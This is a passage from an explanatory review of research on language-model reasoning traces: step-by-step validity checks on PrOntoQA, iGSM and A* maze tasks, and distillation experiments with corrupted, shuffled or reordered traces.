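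Varied wording also helps models generalise. Lin and colleagues found that their model generalised poorly when each arithmetic template appeared with only one set of variable names, even to the same template with different names. Two sets of names per template were enough to solve this. In DataAlchemy, models generalised better to new string lengths when the training text was divided so that it exposed them to several lengths.

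More varied training data doesn't always teach a model a general procedure, as the shuffled arithmetic problems show. Variety can make a shortcut less accurate, but the model must still be able to learn the general procedure. A model that has to answer in one pass may not be able to, while a model that writes out its steps only has to solve one small problem at a time.

The training problems don't always need to be as long as the test problems, either. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes transformers trained by reinforcement learning to follow a chain of links to its end. A model trained on problems of at most four steps also solved every problem in test sets that required up to eleven. It followed the chain link by link, although the reward depended only on the outcome. The task is very simple, since each step repeats the same operation, which may be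 why the model could handle much longer chains than it was trained on.

The accuracy figures for the bracket puzzles count only final answers, which the DataAlchemy results show can be misleading. To find out whether a varied training set produces valid traces as well as correct answers, researchers have to check each step, as they have done with small models trained on generated word problems and mazes.

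## Checking every step against the problem

A program can check a reasoning step only if it can parse the step and identify the premises and earlier steps that the step depends on. This is rarely possible with ordinary prose, so researchers generate problems from small formal systems, such as a set of made-up categories or a maze. The program that generates a problem also records what each step requires, so a second program can check every step a model writes.

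Small models trained on valid traces write valid traces for almost all problems of the lengths they were trained on. On longer problems, more of their correct answers come with invalid traces. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems can solve mazes well but fail on long word problems, so the meaning of a trace matters more in some tasks than in others.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend using mechanical checks where possible, such as verifying arithmetic or running a proof checker, rather than judging whether a trace looks plausible. *VeryTrace* (2026) has a language model translate traces written in ordinary prose into a formal language that a program can check. Unlike a check in a formal world, this one depends on the translation, which can add or hide errors.

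### Sound steps and wrong turns

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, used this approach to study GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT. Their data set, PrOntoQA, contains problems about categories. In a typical problem, the model is told that cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, no carnivore is herbivorous and Fae is a cat. It must then decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Every step uses the same rule: if Fae is a cat and all cats are carnivores, then Fae is a carnivore.

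Most problems used invented categories such as "wumpus", so the models couldn't recall the answers. Each prompt contained eight solved examples. A program translated each sentence of the model's trace back into logic and checked whether it followed from what came before. It also checked whether each valid step was useful. Saparov and He call a step such as "Fae is a mammal" misleading when it follows from the premises but leads away from the proof.

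On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the best model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct proof was usually a misleading step. The model sometimes returned to the correct proof, but this became less likely the longer it had been away from it.

The solved examples could have taught the model to take the category it had just established, find a premise about it and write the conclusion. This procedure always produces valid steps, but it doesn't determine which premise to use when two are about carnivores. So the model followed the premises at each step but didn't reliably work towards the goal.

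Two other results fit this description. On five-step proofs, accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the premises were listed in reverse order. The model also did almost as well with false premises, such as "all mammals are cats", as with invented categories, so it was mostly using what the problem stated. But it did much better when the premises were true in the real world. In those cases it skipped steps, and its accuracy no longer fell as proofs grew from three to five steps, which suggests it filled the gaps with facts it already knew.

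Saparov and He also compared the models' answers with their proofs. Answer accuracy best matched the share of correct proofs when they judged the proofs by a lenient standard that allowed skipped steps and other valid deductions. They concluded that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning. But their proofs had at most five steps, and later experiments with longer problems show mismatches between the correctness of answers and the correctness of traces.

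### Manatees in a salt marsh

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created iGSM, a program that generates synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. Puduppully and colleagues illustrate it with a problem that amounts to this:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
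- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs there are in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is again modulo 23. The solution has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 14

The walruses are irrelevant. No premise mentions the quantities in steps 4 and 5, so deriving them requires knowing that ilea and salivary glands are organs, and knowing to multiply the organs per animal by the number of animals. The program puts the premises in random order, so a model can't solve the problem by using them in the order given.

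A problem's length is the number of operations in its solution. Copying a number counts as one operation, and so does adding, subtracting or multiplying two numbers. By this count, the manatee problem has length five.

In step 4, a model could add the number of manatees per marsh, instead of glands per manatee, to the number of ilea. It would still get 21 + 18 = 16 because the two numbers happen to be equal, but the checker used by Puduppully and colleagues would reject the step for using the wrong quantity. This strictness is useful because the same mistake would give a wrong answer if the two numbers differed.

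The checker is more lenient about how a step combines its inputs. In one trace that passed, the model used the right quantities but paired them wrongly, multiplying the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile and the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard. Mistakes of this kind caused all 20 wrong answers among the 15-operation traces that passed the check.

### The case for learned reasoning

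Ye and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on iGSM problems and argued that the models had learned to reason instead of memorising templates, which are solutions with the names and numbers removed. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates, far more than a model with about 100 million parameters could store. The researchers also kept the templates of the test problems out of the training data.

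Their first piece of evidence is that the models solved longer problems than any in training. A model trained on problems of up to 15 operations solved 99.1% of new problems with 15 operations and 76.8% of those with 23. They counted a solution as correct only if every step passed their checker.

Second, the models almost never calculated anything they didn't need. In the manatee problem, such a model would leave out the walruses. Ye and colleagues took this to mean that the model plans its solution before it starts writing, because by the first step it must have identified which quantities the answer depends on.

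The researchers looked for this plan in the model's internal states. They froze the trained model, gave it a problem and the name of a quantity, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the internal state whether the answer depended on that quantity. On problems with 15 operations, the probe was right 99.8% of the time before the model had written any steps. Other probes could identify which quantities the model had already calculated and which it could calculate next.

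Deeper networks did better than wide, shallow ones. Early layers represented the quantities closest to the question most accurately, while later layers also represented those further back. This pattern is consistent with the model tracing the dependencies back from the question, layer by layer.

The probes also helped explain errors. When the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had often misclassified it as necessary, so an error in the plan often came before the unneeded step.

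Together, these results are strong evidence that the models learned more than a set of finished solutions. But Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces contained only necessary steps. The model might have learned from these traces to write short solutions without selecting the steps that a particular question requires.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues retrained the model using the same recipe, with 124 million parameters and problems of up to 15 operations. They checked answers and traces separately on 4,096 problems of each length. The table gives percentages, and the last column is a percentage of the correct answers only.

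| Operations | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid trace | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 53.2 | 21.4 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 31.6 |

On problems with 15 operations, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On problems with 23, almost a third of the correct answers lacked one, even though the model had trained only on valid traces.

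At that length, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The program couldn't parse 352 of them, sometimes only because the model had written a capital U for a quantity it had never defined. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity. None contained an arithmetic error, so checking only the calculations would have caught none of the invalid traces. Checking for formatting errors and undefined symbols as well would have caught only about half.

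Most of the 377 answers stayed correct by coincidence. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value. In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Zeros are common in iGSM, where about 15% of all answers are 0, because any quantity multiplied by zero is also zero. In problems with larger numbers and fewer zeros, more of these mistakes would probably lead to wrong answers.

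In the full counts, valid traces also ended in correct answers more often than invalid ones. On problems with 23 operations, 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid traces reached the right answer. An invalid trace is therefore a warning sign, although some contain only a harmless slip.

The figure of 31.6% doesn't apply directly to the original model. Ye and colleagues reported correct and valid solutions for 76.8% of the problems with 23 operations, nearly twice as many as in the retest. If their checker was equally strict, at most 23.2% of that model's correct answers could have had invalid traces. Accuracy on these problems was 58.0% in Puduppully and colleagues' first training run and 47.3% in their second. The share of correct answers with valid traces varied much less, at 68% in both runs and 71% in a run with twice as much training.

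### Unneeded steps and a different question

To test whether short solutions are a sign of planning, Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At 15 operations, it averaged 2.45 unneeded quantities per trace, and only 40% of its traces had none. Since 38% of the problems had no unneeded quantities to calculate, the model included extra steps almost whenever it could. Solution length therefore depends heavily on the training traces.

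Surprisingly, this model did better on the longest problems. It solved 68.7% of those with 23 operations, ten points more than the model trained on short solutions. On problems with 15 operations it did worse, solving 86.5% compared with 98.8%. It may have done better on the longest problems because its training traces were longer, so a long trace was closer to what it had seen.

Puduppully and colleagues also noticed that every training question asks for the last quantity in the dependency graph, the one nothing else depends on. In the manatee problem, this is the number of organs per salt marsh. A model that always calculates towards the last quantity would therefore write the same steps as one that works out what the question needs.

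To separate the two, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. For example, if the question becomes how many salivary glands a manatee has, the model no longer needs the total number of organs. The model tended to calculate such totals anyway, but it almost never calculated quantities for the walruses. Of the unneeded quantities it wrote, 89% to 97% belonged to the solution of the original question, although only 18% to 28% of the available unneeded quantities did.

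This is clear evidence of replay, because the model pursued a goal that was no longer in the prompt, but it happened in a minority of cases. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unneeded steps in their trace rose from 0.4% to 3.7% after the question changed. In a version with many more irrelevant premises, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. If the model had always worked towards the last quantity, we would expect far more unneeded steps, even if it stopped as soon as it reached the quantity in the question.

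The usual iGSM questions can't distinguish planning from habit. Puduppully and colleagues' figures for the changed questions suggest that the model mostly adapts its steps to the question but sometimes reverts to the habitual target. That is a weaker claim than their conclusion that short solutions in iGSM result from how the questions are posed.

The probes show the same mixture. With changed questions, the probe for necessary quantities was right 93.4% of the time at 15 operations, down from 99.8%. The original questions were usually about the last quantity, which may also explain why the model represents the dependencies between quantities before it has read the question. Ye and colleagues found this result striking and considered the skill unnecessary for the training data. But a model that learns to predict the whole text can predict the question better if it can identify the last quantity,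 which requires the dependencies.

### Traces from other problems

In the most drastic test, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems paired with their correct answers but with traces from other problems. The model learned to write well-formed traces about quantities that didn't appear in the prompt. In two of the printed examples, it correctly answered questions about a shark's bones and about lizards in a zoo, but both traces were nearly the same few lines about canned peas and canned broth.

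This model correctly answered 82% of the problems with up to 15 operations without writing a single valid trace. Most of those correct answers were on short problems. The model correctly answered nearly all problems with up to four operations, 82% of those with seven and 30% of those with eleven. It scored 20% on problems with 15 operations and 16% to 17% on longer ones, close to the 15% a model would get by always answering 0.

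A third model, trained to give only the answer, makes these results easier to interpret. The table compares the models' accuracy (in percent) and includes two trained on partly shuffled traces.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
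| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model that wrote irrelevant traces did no better than the one that wrote no trace. It must have worked out its answers to short problems inside the network, while the text it wrote was pure replay. So a model can replay a trace and still use the premises to find the answer. Only relevant traces helped on long problems, where the model seems to need written intermediate results.

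### Jumbled openings

In the shuffled versions, Puduppully and colleagues randomly reordered all the tokens in the first sentences of each training trace and left the rest intact. Models trained on these traces had to write the jumbled part themselves, unlike a model that extracts an answer from a finished trace with shuffled steps.

With 10% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy was about the same as with valid traces at every length, although no trace passed the check. The checker can't parse a jumbled opening, so it rejects the whole trace even if every later step is right. The first sentence of a valid trace can't depend on any earlier one, so it often just copies a number from the problem, and jumbling it loses little of the derivation.

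With 30% shuffled, the model was much less accurate than with valid traces, but at 15 operations it still solved 75% of the problems, three times as many as the model without traces. In one printed example, the later steps use the correct values, 13 and 22, for two quantities that appear only in the jumbled block. In another, the model takes a 5 from the block when it needs a 19, and the mistake carries through to the answer. The block seems to work as a poorly labelled store of intermediate results. People can't read such a trace and the checker marks it invalid, but its content still comes from the problem.

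When the researchers shuffled 75% or more, most attempts at problems beyond the training length never reached an answer.

### Search traces in mazes

Mazes gave a very different result. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Before the path, the models wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of open cells, which it has discovered but not yet explored. At each step it explores the open cell n with the lowest value of

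f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It then closes that cell and adds its free neighbours to the list. The trace records each cell that the algorithm opens or closes.

A checking program replays these operations. It rejects a trace if, for example, the model enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list or gives a path that doesn't match its own search. The program checks the path separately and counts any legal route to the goal as correct.

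Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on either 500,000 mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm, or 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. Some models received the correct traces and others traces swapped between mazes. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on three types of test maze. The figure in brackets is the percentage of those paths that came with a valid trace.

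| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson mazes | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 (97.7) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 (0) | 0.2 (0) | 11.7 (0) |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 (89.0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 62.1 (85.2) |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 (0) | 89.1 (0) | 95.4 (0) |

Models trained on swapped traces did as well as those trained on correct traces on familiar Wilson mazes. Among models trained on random walls, those given swapped traces did far better. The swapped-trace models also generalised better to caves, which have open chambers and appeared in neither training set. Repeating the random-wall experiment with different starting parameters gave the same ranking.

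The models with correct traces also show signs of replaying learned patterns. On Wilson mazes, trace length correlated closely with the length of the true A* search (rank correlation 0.98). For the same model on random walls, the correlation was only 0.02. When the start and goal were in open space, where the search is trivial, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

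As in iGSM, validity declined with length. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of the correct paths had valid traces. On mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of the correct paths had valid traces.

### Rewarding the path alone

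Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths regardless of the trace. For the Wilson model with correct traces, accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, while the validity of traces with correct paths stayed about the same, going from 97.1% to 98.2%.

For the corresponding random-wall model, accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace, which is the product of these figures, fell from about 46% to 39%, so the entire gain in accuracy came from correct paths with invalid traces.

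The most common new error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. Across the five types of test maze, this was the first error in 18% of the traces before reinforcement learning and 40% after. The model may have learned to leave out some of the bookkeeping, in which case its search could still have partly followed the maze. A trace was invalid in this experiment if it broke the rules of A*, which is only one way to search a maze.

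The models with swapped traces also improved. On its own kind of maze, the Wilson model reached 99.5% and the random-wall model reached 98.5%, but their traces were still never valid. Reinforcement learning thus did not push any model to correct its traces.

### Why mazes and word problems differ

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tests of generalisation make different demands. An unfamiliar type of maze changes the layout but not the grid size, while a longer word problem requires more operations in sequence. A model can do only a limited number of these in a single pass, so it needs to write down intermediate results that are relevant.

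The form of the answer probably matters too. An iGSM answer is a single number, so the model must finish the whole calculation before writing it. A path is a list of moves, and the model can work out each move after writing the previous one, so the answer in effect contains its own trace, even when the text before it belongs to another maze.

This doesn't explain why swapped traces helped so much more than no trace in the Wilson experiment. Extra tokens sometimes help regardless of their content. Puduppully and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models with calculations that can run in parallel, but didn't replace ordinary traces when steps had to be done in order. Maze solving may be partly parallel, since many dead ends can be ruled out independently, but it is untested whether the swapped traces helped in this way.

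Training on correct search traces also carries a risk. These traces are long and include every dead end, and a model that has learned to rely on its trace can be misled by a mistake in it. A model trained on swapped traces avoids this risk because it has learned that the trace is unrelated to the path. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces also produced malformed traces less often, in 10% of cases compared with 36% for the one trained on correct traces.

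The length experiment included only correct traces, so it can't show whether swapped traces would fail on longer mazes of a familiar type, as they did in iGSM. Testing swapped traces on those mazes would give a direct comparison.

### How much work the meaning does

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use the maze results to argue more broadly that the text before an answer should not be treated as a record of thinking, and that any sense a reader finds in it may be accidental. They accept that traces improve performance, but doubt that a trace leads logically to the answer rather than just changing which tokens are likely to come next.

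Kambhampati and colleagues warn against relying on traces and recommend verifying the answer itself. This warning has good support. Even under ideal conditions, with short sentences and only valid training traces, models wrote invalid traces before correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment in which seeing a trace, or a summary of one, made people trust an answer more whether or not it was right.

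Kambhampati and colleagues' explanation of why traces help is weaker. In mazes, accuracy was high when the training traces were all correct or all swapped, and lower when the two were mixed. The researchers infer that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than meaning. But the swapped traces in iGSM were just as consistently irrelevant, and they helped no more than writing no trace. With relevant traces, accuracy at 15 operations was 98.8% instead of 19.9%. The iGSM retest, which Kambhampati also co-wrote, concludes that the meaning of traces matters for generalisation.

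As an alternative to reasoning, Kambhampati and colleagues propose treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes success more likely. If T is the task and PA the added text, then

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

This inequality is compatible with derivation. Correct intermediate results satisfy it in iGSM, and irrelevant text apparently satisfies it in mazes, so we can't tell from it which kind of text a model is using.

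Work on arithmetic also suggests that the content of a trace can matter. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a model from different stages of training. An earlier, fine-tuned version and the final one represented carried digits about equally well, but the final version's traces were more useful for the other versions to read. The paper suggests this is because a model doesn't have to recover or recompute results that are already written down, though a written result can preserve a mistake as easily as a correct value.

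The maze study itself includes a test that favours correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, and correct traces led to higher accuracy than swapped ones on all five types of maze. The difference was small on Wilson mazes (100% compared with 98.0%) and large on a loop-free type with long corridors that the model hadn't trained on (99.3% compared with 76.6%). On both types, all the correct paths from the model trained on correct traces came with valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But the swapped traces added nothing to this gain, since fine-tuning on paths alone raised accuracy to 99.7%.

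## Training large models on altered traces

Researchers can control all of a small model's training data, but only the last stage of a large pretrained model's training. In distillation, they fine-tune the pretrained model (the student) on traces from a stronger model (the teacher). If they damage the traces before fine-tuning, the student's accuracy afterwards shows which properties of the traces mattered for its learning.

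Student models still learn from traces with wrong answers and many wrong numbers, but they gain little from traces whose steps are out of order. Models can, however, answer maths problems as well from a finished trace with shuffled lines as from one in the original order. The two findings are compatible because reading a trace is a different task from learning to write one.

### Wrong numbers and missing words

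Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct final answers. This raised Qwen's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then repeated the training with damaged traces.

Some changes affected only the content of the steps. The researchers overwrote digits at random, which can produce errors like "1+1=3", or removed keywords such as "wait" and "but" that often introduce second thoughts. In another test, they used the same number of traces, but with wrong final answers.

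The researchers also altered the sequence of steps. They used a language model to divide each trace wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked itself or changed direction, so one step could contain several calculations. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems, but left the worked solution at the end of each response intact.

The table gives the student's average accuracy in percent. The researchers altered 20%, 50% or 100% of the digits and keywords, and 33%, 67% or 100% of the steps.

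| Change to the training traces | 20% or 33% altered | 50% or 67% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits randomised | 64.5 | 64.2 | 2.7 |
| Keywords removed | 62.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong answers gave 63.1% accuracy, 3.2 points less than training on correct ones. Differences of this size mean little here, because removing a fifth of the keywords lowered accuracy more than removing all of them, and one of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. But altering two thirds or more of the steps lowered accuracy by 9 to 22 points, which is too much to dismiss as noise.

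Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. The first row of the table contradicts this, because randomising every digit did far more damage than any change to the steps. With 70% of the digits randomised, the student still scored 62.0%. If r is the share of digits overwritten, each with a random digit from 0 to 9, the original digit appears with probability

(1 − r) + r/10

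At r = 0.7, the original digit appears with probability 0.37 and each of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.07. The original digit is still by far the most common, so a student can treat the errors as noise. At r = 1, all ten digits are equally likely, and a student trained on the traces learns to write random numbers.

The student also already solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH-500 before fine-tuning, so it had little arithmetic to learn and could supply correct numbers where the traces had wrong ones.

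### Steps in the wrong order

Training on fully shuffled steps left the student about as accurate as before fine-tuning. It still wrote long traces with many keywords, but over 92% of its responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made.

The student trained on shuffled traces was replaying a learned step pattern. Most steps in the original traces reconsider something, and shuffling could put any of them first, so the student learned to begin by reconsidering. Students trained on traces with replaced steps made similar mistakes, such as announcing a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

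Deleting steps also shortened the traces, which may explain part of the loss. Length is less likely to explain the effects of replacing or shuffling steps, since replacement generally preserved the length of the training traces and students trained on shuffled steps wrote long responses.

Having the steps in the correct order isn't enough either. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained the student model on short, conventional solutions instead, its average accuracy fell to about 44%. They suggest that student models need to see how a solver deals with errors and dead ends, which such solutions leave out.

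### Learning from wrong solutions

A larger study supports the finding about wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They trained some student models on the 22,222 attempts with correct answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, those trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers.

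The researchers also tested the student models on the training problems. With the standard training loss, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training only on attempts with wrong answers, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones. If the model had mainly memorised solutions, it should have repeated the wrong answers.

The improvement didn't require new problems. Students did about equally well whether their traces came from 500 problems or 16,000, when the total number of attempts was the same. They also gained about as much from problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight as from 3,000 randomly chosen problems.

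Yu, Liang and colleagues propose an explanation they call the Behavioral Hypothesis, which is that distillation mainly teaches student models to organise knowledge they already have into a long, structured solution. The results support this, but they don't show that students can learn from invalid reasoning in general. The researchers sorted the traces by final answer alone, so a trace with one slip in its last line counts as wrong even if every other step is valid.

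### Deleting steps from two teachers' traces

The harm from deletion depends on the teacher model. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces with correct final answers from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. They trained four student models on each teacher's traces, and the gpt-oss traces gave better results every time. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.7% over five benchmarks with gpt-oss traces and 57.4% with DeepSeek traces.

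Yet the students learned to predict the DeepSeek traces more accurately. Their training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 per token on those traces, compared with about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. DeepSeek's traces contain more routine, easily predicted text, which lowers the average loss. Imitating a teacher's steps more closely therefore doesn't necessarily make a student better at solving problems.

The researchers had a language model label the steps in a sample of traces. In DeepSeek's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% deduced something from what came before. The figures for gpt-oss were 22.5% and 74.6%. DeepSeek also often moved from one proposal to the next without working out the first, and student models trained on its traces did the same.

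The researchers then deleted a random 10% of the steps from each trace and retrained the students. These steps were mostly single sentences or lines, much smaller than those in the earlier shuffling experiment. Students trained on gpt-oss traces lost much more accuracy than those trained on DeepSeek traces, and some of the DeepSeek students improved on individual benchmarks. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast when they deleted 20% or 30% of the steps.

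A plausible explanation is that later steps in the gpt-oss traces more often depended on the deleted steps, while many of DeepSeek's steps belonged to abandoned attempts. Another test supports this. Training Qwen3-8B only on the half of the DeepSeek traces with the smallest share of steps containing words like "perhaps" and "alternatively" raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%. Training on the half with the largest share gave 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so the gain didn't come from shorter traces.

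### Reordering what the dependency graph allows

Randomly shuffling the steps breaks both their familiar order and their dependencies. To separate these effects, He et al. reordered steps only where the dependency graph allowed it. In a parallel experiment, they shuffled only the premises.

The researchers trained three models on about 1,000 problems from each of three logic data sets. In the premise experiment, the models learned to give answers without writing traces, and the altered training set added one copy of each problem with its premises shuffled. In the step experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the traces and identified which premises and earlier steps each step used. Only about 600 problems per data set received a copy with its steps reordered.

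The table gives percent accuracy on RuleTaker, where the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. Each cell lists accuracy on test problems with the premises in their original order, then with the premises shuffled.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.65 / 68.65 | 65.35 / 62.80 | 52.90 / 53.20 |
| Answers, with shuffled premises added | 81.70 / 80.15 | 72.20 / 71.30 | 70.95 / 69.20 |
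| Traces | 81.05 / 78.80 | 76.60 / 74.65 | 81.55 / 77.00 |
| Traces, with reordered steps added | 84.60 / 82.70 | 75.50 / 72.25 | 84.10 / 82.80 |

Shuffling the premises improved accuracy for every model on all three data sets. Reordering the steps helped less, with average gains of 1.4 to 4.6 points across the data sets, and Llama-2-13B did slightly worse on RuleTaker.

### An order habit or more data

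He et al. interpret the gains as evidence that models rely on fixed sequences and that training on varied orders teaches them logical equivalence. If so, training on shuffled premises should help most when the test premises are shuffled too. But Llama-3-8B gained almost as much on the original order (11.05 points) as on shuffled premises (11.5 points). Before the extra training, shuffling had lowered its score by only two points, so reliance on a fixed order can explain very little of the gain.

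The extra copies also doubled the amount of training. When the researchers compared models after the same number of training steps, the one trained with shuffled copies was still better, so longer training can't explain the whole gain. But by then, the model trained without them had seen each text about twice as often, which makes memorisation easier. Training on copies with new wording but the same premise order would test whether the gain depends on changing the order or whether any variation would produce it.

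The results also vary unpredictably with the degree of shuffling. When the added copies had a Kendall's tau of about −0.6 relative to the original order, Llama-3-8B scored 80.55% on RuleTaker. At −0.2 it scored 64.25%, which is worse than with no added copies, and at 0 it scored 74.80%. These jumps suggest that results differ a lot between training runs, so the exact size of any single gain is unreliable.

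Accuracy on RuleTaker rose from 77.30% with one shuffled copy per problem to 83.45% with three, then fell to 77.65% with five. Shuffling premises as well as reordering steps usually gave worse results than reordering steps alone. Moderate variation most likely produced the main gain by making a small data set harder to memorise.

In another, more direct test of the importance of dependencies, He and colleagues reordered the steps at random, ignoring the dependency graph. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in natural language, Llama-3-8B scored 69.21% with shuffled premises, compared with 76.85% when the reordering respected dependencies. The difference was mostly small on the other two data sets.

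To explain this, they measured how freely the steps of a trace can move:

TFI = (number of valid orders) / m!

where TFI stands for topological freedom index and m is the number of steps. The trace B, C, D in the letter problem has one valid order out of six, so its TFI is about 0.17. In half of the FOLIO traces, the TFI was below 0.1, while in 44% of the RuleTaker traces it was above 0.9. Random reordering often breaks dependencies in the first group and rarely does in the second. But a high value may also mean that GPT-4o-mini wrote a list of loosely related remarks instead of a derivation, and He and colleagues acknowledge that these traces may need improvement.

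### Reading in any order, writing in one

If the training trace for the letter problem begins "C holds, so D holds", the student learns to state C before establishing it. When it later writes its own trace, it may do the same, with no earlier result to support the claim.

A model that only has to extract the answer from a finished trace doesn't have this difficulty, because the trace already contains the results. The order of the lines can therefore matter for learning to write a trace even if it doesn't matter for reading one.

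An experiment on preventing distillation supports this explanation. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, had GPT-4o rewrite traces so that each intermediate conclusion came before the reasoning for it. In the letter problem, this would give "D holds, because A gives B, B gives C and C gives D". People often explain things this way, as when they state a lemma before its proof. In a small survey, most participants judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

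Students learned less from the rewritten traces than from the originals. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 60.8% accuracy on four benchmarks after training on the original traces and 49.8% after training on the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 69.8% and 63.7%, respectively. A student trained on the rewritten traces has to state each conclusion before writing the steps that would help it get there.

The rewriting also removed self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and Ding and colleagues don't separate the effect of this from the effect of changing the order of the conclusions. They argue that self-talk strongly affects training because it is hard for student models to predict. In the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, removing all such keywords lowered scores by only about three points, which suggests that the order of the conclusions caused much of the harm. The comparison is indirect because the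 two groups used different traces.

The rewritten traces had a regular format, so a consistent pattern isn't enough for a student to learn well. The gains from reordering steps within the dependency graph suggest that students can learn from different orders as long as each step's inputs come before it, as in a derivation. But these studies measured accuracy without checking the students' traces step by step, so some correct answers may have come with invalid traces.

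### Combining skills without a model solution

In distillation, the student imitates a solution it is given, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find its own. The arithmetic and chess experiments suggest that the model can sometimes find solutions beyond those it already had.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who argue that reinforcement learning often helps a model solve problems in fewer attempts without extending the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. It also cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that knows two operations can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other.

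Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but they nearly always failed problems that required both.

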